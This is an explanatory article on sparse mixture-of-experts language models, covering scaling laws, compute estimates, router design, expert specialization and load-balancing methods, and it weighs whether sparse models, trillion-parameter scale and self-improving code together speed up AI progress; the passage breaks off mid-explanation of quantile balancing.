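# Sparse expert models, trillion-parameter scale and self-improving code as drivers of AI progress

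## The three proposed drivers and the quantities that measure them

People often cite sparse expert models, trillion-parameter scale and self-improving code together to explain why AI systems improve so quickly. A sparse expert model, or mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, is a language model that stores many small subnetworks, called "experts", and uses only a few of them for each word. Trillion-parameter scale refers to the size of the largest models, which have more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Self-improving code includes programs that edit their own source code and AI systems that write the software developers use to build the next model.

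The argument linking the three drivers begins with sparse expert models, which make a trillion parameters practical because the developer stores every parameter but computes with only a fraction of them at a time. Larger models are more capable, the argument continues, and more capable models write better code. Some of that code improves AI systems themselves, which then write better code again, so capability grows faster. Parts of this argument may well be right, but it connects the number of parameters stored to the speed of capability growth through several quantities that have different units and need not change together.

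### What a language model computes

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. These weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, and programmers don't choose them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, explains that a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over a very large set of examples. The parameters normally stay fixed after training. Running the trained model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

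Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer layer has two parts. Attention lets each position in the text draw on the others. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately, and it is the part that sparse models usually divide into experts. Its formula is short:

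FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the list of numbers that represents one token. The layer multiplies it by a first matrix of weights W₁, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂ (b₁ and b₂ are small corrections). In the 2017 design, the list has 512 numbers. The first matrix widens it to 2,048 and the second narrows it back to 512, which takes about 2.1 million weights per layer. With the standard proportions given in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), these layers hold two thirds of a transformer's parameters outside the vocabulary tables.

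In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. The pretraining loss measures its error as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a single token is 0.69 when p is one half, 1.39 when p is one quarter, and 0 when p is 1. Kaplan and colleagues found that the average loss falls along smooth curves as model size, data and compute grow. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 when nothing else limits the model. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law.

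Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as programming exercises, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, points out that any task a program can grade automatically can be used, and developers train their models extensively in this way. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of this training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

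### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Two rules of thumb, which go back to Kaplan and colleagues, turn a model's size into a cost:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Running compute ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. In an ordinary, dense model, that means all of them. The second rule has a factor of 2 because each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition during the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how every parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, it has to calculate corrections for both the parameters and the inputs. This adds 4 to the forward pass's 2, giving the factor of 6 for training.

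*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists a dense model with 1 billion parameters and 20.2 billion training tokens. Training it takes 6 × 1 billion × 20.2 billion, or about 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Running it takes 2 billion FLOP per token, so writing a 500-token answer takes about a trillion. Once the model has processed some 60 billion tokens for users, three times the training data, running it has used as much compute as training it did. A popular model can easily use more compute for running than for training.

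Both rules ignore the compute that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which is small for short texts and grows with length. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it equals all the other compute once the number of tokens in the text reaches twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For a width of 8,192, that happens at about 98,000 tokens. A developer who does a lot of reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate all the attempts, which a count of pretraining tokens misses.

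### Why size is not capability

A 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory is still the clearest demonstration that a model with more parameters isn't always more capable. At the time, developers put most of any extra compute into bigger models. This followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training takes smaller and smaller steps), which Kaplan and colleagues had not matched to the length of each run in their 2020 experiments.

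One of their fits shows where the trade-off comes from:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens; the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The middle term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the last shrinks as it is trained on more text. Training compute is about 6ND, so if compute is fixed, a larger N requires a smaller D. One term then falls while the other rises, and the loss is lowest at an intermediate model size.

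Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was well past that point. They used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute by the rule of thumb | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
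| Running compute per token | 560 billion FLOP | 140 billion FLOP |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

(The rule of thumb puts the two budgets about 17% apart. Hoffmann and colleagues, with a more detailed count, treat them as equal, at roughly 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.)

The comparison has three limitations. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) and a slightly different mix of text. More training text also raises the chance that it included test material, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues rely more on exam-style tests than on text prediction. And they had only two runs at this scale. Still, Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 exam subjects with a quarter of the parameters, and the changes in optimizer and text mix seem unlikely to account for that.

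Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 recipe uses about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that takes less compute to run. The 2022 figures still explain the appeal of sparse experts. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that compute-optimal training of a dense trillion-parameter model would take 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 221 times the compute used to train Gopher.

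### Measuring capability and its growth

Much of the evidence on self-improvement concerns language model agents, which are models that work on a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies those tools, keeps the model running from one step to the next and often provides some memory. Changing the scaffold can change what an agent achieves without changing the model's parameters.

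Algorithmic efficiency measures improvements in methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new technique reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled.

Capability is harder to measure, because any single test soon becomes too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits many tests at once, and the research group Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model gets one number, and each test gets a difficulty on the same scale. A model whose number equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, the expected score rises from 25% at an ECI of 140 to 72% at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page. Epoch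 AI sets the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Its *FAQ* explains that only differences between scores are meaningful, since the scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. For some Claude models, their fit predicts scores that are too low on a coding test and too high on a test that involves images.

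A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The time horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The estimates are also imprecise. For example, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

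Discussions of AI progress tend to conflate four quantities. Parameter count is the number of learned values a model stores. Training compute is the number of operations used to train it, measured in FLOP. Capability is how well the model performs, measured on a scale such as the ECI. The rate of capability growth is measured across a series of models and their dates, in units such as ECI points per year.

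Of these quantities, capability and its growth rate are the easiest to confuse. Suppose the best models gain 10 ECI points a year, and someone finds a technique worth 5 points. Every later model then scores 5 points above the old trend, which puts it half a year ahead, but scores still rise by 10 points a year. For growth to speed up, researchers would have to find such techniques more often than before, or find ones worth more points.

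### The claim as a chain of premises

With these terms the argument breaks into steps, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. For the same compute per token, a model with many experts, most of them idle at any moment, reaches a lower pretraining loss than a dense model.
2. The saving survives on real hardware, so that developers can train and run models with over a trillion parameters at a bearable price.
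3. The lower loss turns into higher capability on useful tasks, software among them.
4. AI systems use that skill to improve AI systems, by rewriting their own scaffolds or by writing code for the next model.
5. Those improvements speed up research as a whole, beyond the particular tests that guided them, and capability grows faster per year.
6. The faster growth sustains itself: the growth rate keeps rising even when the number of people, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stay fixed.

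Even if sparse models take little compute to run and AI writes much of a laboratory's code, it doesn't follow that AI progress is self-reinforcing. Self-improving code also depends less on the other two drivers than it appears to, since rewriting a scaffold requires neither a sparse model nor a trillion parameters.

Cunningham and colleagues' basic model of the feedback supports the same point, because it does not include parameter count. In the model, algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine capability, and capability and human labor together produce the next gains in efficiency. A sparse design can enter the model only as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and only if it lowers the compute needed for a given capability. A larger training run enters as compute.

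## How a sparse expert layer works

In some or all of its transformer layers, a mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with many experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Each expert has its own weights and the same general form as an ordinary feed-forward layer, usually with a smaller inner width.

### One token through the layer

Attention has already run when a token reaches the experts, so the token arrives as a list of numbers, h, that also reflects the text before it. The layer then works in four steps:

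1. The router computes a score for each expert. It usually holds one row of weights per expert, multiplies that row by h entry by entry, and adds up the products.
2. The program keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. It turns the k scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Each selected expert processes h, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

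Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, put this into one formula:

y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), summed over the experts i in TopK(s(h))

Here s(h) is the list of router scores, one per expert, and TopK(s(h)) is the set of k experts with the highest scores. Expert i has output Eᵢ(h), a list as long as h, and weight gᵢ(h). The output of the layer is y. A standard transformer adds y to the token's representation and passes the sum to the next layer.

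The weights usually come from the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over the kept experts j

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. The program keeps experts 1 and 2. Since exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, dividing each by their sum, 10.11, gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (1, 0) and expert 2 outputs (3, −2), the layer outputs 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (3, −2), which is (1.54, −0.54). The layer doesn't run experts 3 and 4 for this token, but the router may well pick them for the next one.

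Designs differ in how they compute the weights in step 3. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides by the total over the kept experts, as in the example. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) applies the softmax to all the experts and then drops the low scorers. Both methods select the same two experts, because the softmax preserves the order of the scores, but the second gives them weights of 0.61 and 0.22. With k = 1, the choice of method determines whether the router can learn at all.

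### How the router learns

Training uses gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. But the gradient of the selection step is zero almost everywhere, and it doesn't exist at the points where the selection changes. If expert 3's score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, expert 3 stays in third place and the output doesn't change. Once its score passes expert 2's score of 1.0, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and the output jumps.

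The router learns through the weights of the experts that made the cut, which do change smoothly with their scores. Differentiating the formula for y gives, for a kept expert i:

∂y/∂sᵢ = gᵢ (Eᵢ(h) − y)

Raising an expert's score moves the layer's output toward that expert's own output. Training raises the score if this move would lower the loss, and lowers the score if it would increase the loss. In the example, raising expert 1's score from 2.0 to 2.1 increases its weight from 0.731 to 0.750.

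When the layer keeps two experts, training corrects their scores by equal and opposite amounts. If expert 1 is consistently more useful for tokens of this kind, expert 2's score keeps falling and eventually drops below expert 3's. Expert 3 then replaces expert 2, so the set of chosen experts changes even though no gradient passes through the choice.

An expert that isn't selected for a token, however, learns nothing from it. If the weights are normalized over only the selected experts, its row in the router gets no correction either. Chance differences at the start of training can therefore persist. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on the language model of the same name, explains that experts the router happens to favor early get more tokens and stronger gradients, which makes the router still more likely to pick them. Motif 3's developers add random noise to the scores early in training so that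 other experts are also selected, then gradually reduce it. Developers also use separate mechanisms to keep the experts evenly used.

### From soft mixtures to one expert per token

Mixtures of experts are older than deep learning. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several separate networks together, and each came to handle a subset of the training cases. A gating network, the ancestor of the router, weighted the experts for each input. Training shifted weight toward the experts that did better than average on a case and corrected each expert in proportion to its share of the credit. An expert that was slightly better on some kind of input was therefore trained more on it, and its lead grew. On a vowel discrimination task, this procedure divided the problem into subtasks that very simple networks could solve.

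In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton compared a mixture of experts with a single network on a vowel recognition task and found that the mixture generalized better on many variations of the task. The mixture was soft, meaning that every expert had a weight above zero. All the experts therefore had to run on every input, and computation grew in proportion to their number. In 2013, Eigen and colleagues placed experts inside the layers of a deep network, but they still had to run all of them.

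Shazeer and colleagues at Google avoided that extra computation in 2017 with the sparsely gated layer. It keeps only the k highest scores and sets all other weights to exactly zero, so the computer can skip those experts. A common way to program this, used in *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (2026), is to replace the other scores with minus infinity before the softmax. The 2017 layer also added noise to the scores, which helps spread tokens across the experts. Its experts were feed-forward networks between recurrent layers, which language models used to process text word by word before transformers.

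GShard (2020), also from Google, moved the sparse layer into the transformer, where it replaced feed-forward layers. GShard sends each token to at most two experts. The highest-scoring expert always runs, and the second runs with a probability that depends on its weight. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports that GShard uses two because one expert did worse and more than two added little.

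Switch Transformer (2021) nevertheless sends each token to only one expert, the simplest form of routing. It computes the softmax over all experts, because a softmax over only the selected expert would always give a weight of 1, and the router would get no gradient. In the four-expert example, Switch Transformer would multiply expert 1's output by 0.61, a weight that still depends on the expert's score.

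Current designs have mostly returned to using several experts per token, and good evidence supports this choice. Across more than 2,000 training runs, Li and colleagues compared layers with the same number of active parameters and found that one full-size expert did worse than the trend for smaller experts predicted. They suggest that with one active expert, each token updates only one row of the router, so the rows never adjust to one another. This can't be the whole explanation for a router like Switch Transformer's, because its softmax denominator includes every expert's score, so each token updates every row.

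### Small experts, shared experts and sigmoid scores

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeekMoE, which split the experts into smaller ones and ran more of them, and added experts that always run.

The case for small experts starts from the number of combinations they allow. A layer that runs 2 of 16 experts can form 120 pairs. Splitting each expert into four and running 8 of the resulting 64 allows about 4.4 billion combinations, with the same number of expert parameters and the same expert computation per token. Jha and colleagues measure granularity as an expert's inner width divided by that of a dense feed-forward layer, so a smaller fraction means smaller experts. Expert counts have grown accordingly. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from a Korean government project, describes an increase from 192 to 256 routed experts with no increase in active parameters.

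Most of those billions of combinations may be useless, so the count by itself proves little. In a more informative control experiment, Li and colleagues cut a dense feed-forward layer into two, four or eight parts and ran all the parts for every token. The model got worse at every size they tried. Small experts evidently help only when the layer also stores parameters it doesn't use for every token. Mixing large and small experts in one layer brought no gain either.

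The always-on experts have the name shared experts, and those that the router picks are routed experts. With shared experts S₁, S₂ and so on, the output becomes the following sum:

y = S₁(h) + S₂(h) + … + Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h)

Nearly every token needs some basic skills, such as grammar. Without shared experts, many routed experts might each have to learn these skills. Shared experts can hold them instead, so the routed experts can learn the rest. He and colleagues give a statistical version of this argument, in which removing the common structure simplifies the remaining learning problem.

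Li and colleagues added a shared expert to many configurations, shrinking the routed part to keep the number of active parameters the same, and the results were equal or worse every time. Their largest model had 6.6 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently. Still, the popularity of shared experts among developers is only weak evidence that they improve a model's predictions, especially since developers may have practical reasons for using them. For example, a shared expert can start work while the system is still sending tokens to the routed ones.

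Designs also differ in how they turn scores into weights. In a softmax over all experts, raising one expert's score lowers every other expert's weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), maps each score independently to a number between 0 and 1. For the four scores in the example, it gives 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. Keeping the top two and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45, a more even split than the softmax's 0.73 and 0.27. *Motif 3* treats sigmoid routing as established practice, although Elango and colleagues' 2026 design still uses a softmax.

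### Experts in a compressed space

Elango and colleagues at NVIDIA started with the time it takes to run a sparse model. An operator spreads the experts over many chips, and each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. For one widely used model with 128 experts on 64 chips, they estimated that under heavy load this traffic takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. When few users are waiting, reading the experts' weights from memory is the slowest step. Both the traffic and the memory reads take longer as the list of numbers that represents each token grows.

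Elango and colleagues' solution, LatentMoE, uses one matrix to compress the list h from d numbers to a smaller number, ℓ. The routed experts work entirely on the compressed list, and a second matrix expands their combined output back to d numbers. The inner width of each expert stays the same, since narrowing it would reduce what the expert can compute. The recommended version uses the saved computing resources to add experts. If the list is half as long, the layer stores twice as many experts and runs twice as many per token. A list that is too short loses information the task needs. The researchers report better accuracy for the same computing resources in models of up to 95 billion parameters, though they were testing their own design.

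Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses a variant that its developers call Stable LatentMoE. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-MoE K3*, wrote software at Alibaba to run this layer faster, and their description makes it possible to follow one token through it:

1. The token arrives as 7,168 numbers. The router computes 896 scores, one per routed expert, and applies the sigmoid.
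2. To each result the program adds a correction specific to that expert and keeps the 16 highest. The correction affects only which experts run. Their weights come from the uncorrected sigmoid values, divided by the sum of the 16.
3. A matrix compresses the token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584.
4. Each of the 16 experts widens or narrows this list through its own weights, from 3,584 numbers to 3,072 and back to 3,584.
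5. The layer adds up the 16 weighted outputs, rescales the sum to a standard size and expands it to 7,168 numbers.
6. Two shared experts process the original, uncompressed token, and the layer adds their outputs to the result.

In each layer, the router has about 6.4 million weights and each routed expert has about 33 million. At full width, each expert would have about 66 million.

"Stable" refers to additions that keep training under control. Kimi (2026), as the Moonshot team signs its announcement, explains that with only 16 of 896 experts active, routing and optimization become major problems in their own right. In many recent models, each expert multiplies two terms that it computes from its input, a design called SwiGLU, and the product can grow without limit. One of K3's additions caps both terms:

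[4 tanh(a/4) σ(a)] × [25 tanh(b/25)]

Here a and b are two numbers that the expert computes from its input, σ is the sigmoid, and tanh is a curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The product can never exceed 4 × 25 = 100 in size, so no single value can grow large enough to disrupt the layers that follow. The rescaling in step 5 also limits the size of values. Apart from such additions, K3's layer is essentially the same as the one in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Smaller experiments use the same pattern. For example, the model in *Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026) halves the list from 1,024 numbers to 512 and runs 8 of 256 routed experts plus one shared expert.

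### Ensembles, pruned models and teams of agents

An expert in a transformer is one part of one layer. It trains jointly with the rest of the network and can't predict anything alone. An ensemble, by contrast, is a set of complete models that each make a prediction, and a program combines the predictions, often with the same weights for every input. People sometimes describe a mixture-of-experts model as a committee of models, but that description fits the 1991 system better than a current one.

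Weights that vary with the input also let a layer represent more functions, as He and colleagues show using experts that each output a fixed number regardless of the input. Averaging these experts with fixed weights always gives the same number, but a router that changes the weights with the input can combine them to approximate any continuous function. This holds even when only k experts run, provided there are enough to choose from.

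A sparse expert model has to keep all its experts available, because those unused for one token may be needed for the next. Pruning, by contrast, permanently removes weights from a trained network, so the model needs less memory but can't use those weights for any later token.

Agents in a team are whole models that exchange text, whereas experts are parts of one model and exchange no messages. Each sparse layer selects experts anew for every token. Kimi's model card for K3 lists 93 layers, one of them dense, so a single token passes through 92 × 16 = 1,472 routed experts, 16 in each sparse layer, and a 500-token answer involves 92 × 500 = 46,000 separate selections. The same model can also run as a team of agents. In one demonstration, Kimi had it analyze 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 subagents at once, each of which used the model's experts in the ordinary way.

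### What experts specialize in

Training only lowers the prediction error, and the expert subnetworks come to divide the work in whatever way helps with that. Nobody assigns law to one and chemistry to another, though the word "expert" suggests it.

In an early example, Hampshire and Waibel trained six experts to recognize speech sounds from six Japanese speakers. Five of the speakers each ended up with their own expert, and the system handled the sixth, a man, by combining the experts of the other three men. Nowlan and Hinton found that how the work is divided among experts depends strongly on the information the gating network receives. In a language model, the router receives the representation of one token at a time, and a linear score can divide the space of representations only along flat boundaries. It would be natural for such a router to sort tokens by features of the token itself.

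Studies of trained models largely support this. Google's ST-MoE (2022) found experts that handled mostly punctuation, verbs, proper names or numbers. Mixtral of Experts (2024), which describes a model with eight experts per layer, found that papers on biology and on philosophy used the experts in nearly the same proportions, while the indentation in program code repeatedly went to the same experts. OLMoE (2024) is an exception. Its model has 64 smaller experts per layer, and they showed clearer preferences for certain kinds of text, such as scientific papers and code, so smaller experts may leave more room for specialization by subject.

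In a 2026 experiment, Jha and colleagues studied when the division forms and what drawbacks it can have. They trained dense and sparse models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, with 8 to 128 experts per layer in the sparse ones. The training text came from web pages, program code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles. They fixed the total number of training tokens for each model size but varied how much of the text was unique, so some models were trained on everything once and others on a small collection many times. They then analyzed which experts the routers activated and those experts' outputs.

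In all the sparse models, the routers settled on their choices early in training. From then on, each expert trained on a small and nearly fixed share of the tokens, so when the text repeated, it trained on the same few examples again. Models with more specialized experts also overfitted more, meaning that they memorized the training text and got worse on new text. Repetition began to harm the sparse models at four passes through the text and the dense models at about eight. The link between specialization and overfitting is only a correlation, but it is consistent with a test of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so makes memorizing harder. Dropout reduced the damage, and with enough of it the sparse models beat the dense ones even after more than 64 passes.

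## Keeping the experts evenly used

A sparse model benefits from an expert's parameters only if the router sends tokens to that expert. Without intervention, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, a problem researchers call routing collapse. Experts that happen to receive more tokens early get more training, which leads the router to send them even more tokens.

Uneven use also wastes time, because operators spread the experts over many chips and a layer can't finish before its busiest chip does. Suppose a layer has four experts, each on its own chip, and sends each of 1,000 tokens to one expert. If the tokens are split evenly, each chip processes 250. If one expert gets 700 and the others get 100 each, the layer takes 2.8 times as long, and the other three chips are idle for six sevenths of that time.

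*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) collects cases of this problem in large models from developers' reports. In NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in the first sparse layer received 4.8 times its fair share of tokens early in pretraining and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens, even though the developers used two balancing methods at once. In the median layer, the busiest expert's load stayed near 1.2 times its fair share.

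### A penalty for uneven use

GShard and Switch Transformer, the two early Google designs, add a penalty to the training loss. Switch Transformer's version is:

balancing loss = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over all experts i

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts, if the shares and the average probabilities are both 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, then N × Σ fᵢPᵢ is 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. If the shares and probabilities are all 0.25, the result is 1.

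The formula needs both quantities because fᵢ comes from counting tokens and has no useful gradient. Training treats fᵢ as a fixed number and adjusts Pᵢ, which changes smoothly with the router's scores. In the example, the downward push on expert 1's probability is seven times as strong as on each of the others.

The penalty's value can be misleading, though. If the router gives expert 1 a probability of 0.26 for every token and the other three about 0.247 each, expert 1 gets all the tokens, yet N × Σ fᵢPᵢ is only 1.04. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises the related objection that the penalty can change even when the router selects the same experts.

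A larger α evens out the load, but according to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), it can harm performance on the model's main task when the balancing gradients conflict with specialization.

### Capacity and dropped tokens

A penalty encourages balance without guaranteeing it, so a program that reserves a fixed amount of memory for each expert also needs a hard limit. This limit is the expert's capacity:

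capacity = capacity factor × tokens × experts per token / number of experts

With 1,000 tokens, four experts, one expert per token and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 312 places (312.5, rounded down). If 700 tokens are sent to one expert, it processes 312 and drops 388. A dropped token skips the expert and continues to the next layer with the representation it already had. The other three experts fill 300 of their 936 places, and the program pads the remaining 636 with empty entries. A capacity factor of 2.8 would avoid dropping any tokens in this example, but the layer would reserve 2,800 places for 1,000 tokens.

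Dropless systems set no such limit, so every token reaches its experts, but the chip that holds a popular expert needs more memory and time. *Memory-Efficient Expert Routing for Distributed MoE Training* (Tarafder, Kestor and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory problem by passing the experts' weights around a ring of chips while the tokens stay where they are. Each chip then holds a predictable number of tokens. A chip can still be idle during a step if few of its tokens need the experts that have just arrived.

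### Letting experts choose tokens

Another solution is expert-choice routing, in which each expert selects the tokens that score highest for it, up to a fixed number, rather than each token selecting its experts. With 1,000 tokens and four experts, each expert takes its top 250, so the load is even and no balancing loss is needed. However, several experts may take the same token, and some tokens may get no expert.

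The bigger difficulty for ordinary language models is that a token's place in an expert's top 250 depends on all the other tokens in the batch, including those that come later in the text. When the model is writing an answer, those later tokens don't exist yet. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ranking with a threshold estimated from a running average over past batches. An expert then takes any token above its threshold, regardless of later tokens.

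Diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, avoid the difficulty. Jinjie Ni's team found no noticeable difference in performance between the two kinds of routing, and expert choice processed tokens faster. The team used shared experts so that tokens no routed expert had taken were still processed.

### Keeping the router's scores small

ST-MoE, Google's 2022 design, added the router z-loss, which addresses numerical errors but does not even out the load. For each token, the penalty is the square of ln Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over all the experts' scores. Scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 give a penalty of about 6.2 before weighting. Adding 10 to each score leaves the softmax weights unchanged but raises the penalty to about 156.

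Large scores are a problem because chips often store numbers with few digits. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighboring numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. In the softmax, a difference of 0.5 changes the ratio between two experts' weights by a factor of 1.65. The z-loss keeps scores in a range where rounding matters less, but it adds another term to the loss and another strength to tune.

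### Correcting the selection directly

DeepSeek-V3 (2024) balances its experts mainly outside the loss, with a correction to each expert's score that, like the one in Kimi K3's layer, affects only the selection. After each training step, the program updates this correction, called the expert's bias:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(fair share − load of expert i)

The step size u is usually 0.001. If four experts have loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first expert's bias falls by 0.001 and each of the other biases rises by 0.001. The method adds no balancing gradient that could interfere with the prediction task. Hernanz reports that most recent open models have adopted it, though some also keep a small balancing loss.

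However, the biases correct an imbalance only after a delay. If the router scores expert 1 higher than the other experts by 0.1 for every token, the biases need about 50 steps to cancel the difference, and the router keeps learning in the meantime. Hernanz measured a longer delay in models with 55 million and 108 million active parameters, trained with Muon, an optimizer that many recent models use. The inputs to the first router had a large component in common, so the router favored the same experts for all tokens. The biases took hundreds of steps to cancel this, while the busiest expert received on average four to seven times its fair share. Subtracting the batch average from the router's inputs removed the overload and barely changed the loss. The models tested are far smaller than the ones whose training recipes prompted the study.

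*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proves that, if the router's scores stay fixed, the rule eventually brings every expert's load within N − 1 tokens of the target. For 256 experts that is 255 tokens, a negligible number in a batch of millions. In real training, however, the scores change at every step.

The American company Arcee AI modified the rule for Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, point out that a fixed step can't settle on the right value: an expert with 26% of the tokens gets the same correction as one with 70%, so near balance the bias keeps jumping back and forth. Their replacement is called SMEBU, for Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates. It has four steps:

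1. For each expert, compute the relative error v = (average load − expert's load) / average load.
2. Multiply tanh(2v) by 0.0005 to get the proposed change. The tanh function limits large corrections and leaves small ones nearly proportional to the error.
3. Subtract the average change across experts, so that the biases don't all drift together.
4. Average the result equally with the running value from earlier steps, and add this new running value to the bias.

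With four experts, a load of 70% gives v = −1.8, and tanh(2v) is close to its limit of −1. A load of 26% gives v = −0.04 and a correction about 8% as large. The developers also tried corrections with no upper limit, which evened out the load quickly at first but made training unstable later. SMEBU has three settings to tune, compared with one for the original rule.

Kimi K3 uses Quantile Balancing, which calculates what the bias should be and sets it directly. Jianlin Su derived the method in *MoE World Tour* (2026) by treating balance as an assignment problem. The aim is to match tokens with experts to maximize the total score while giving every expert the same number of tokens.

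For each token, let τ be the corrected score that an expert has to exceed to be selected. Expert i with score sᵢ gets the token if its bias is greater than τ − sᵢ. The program computes this gap for all the tokens in the batch and sets the bias so that the right fraction of the gaps lies below it:

bᵢ = the k/N quantile of (τ − sᵢ) over the batch

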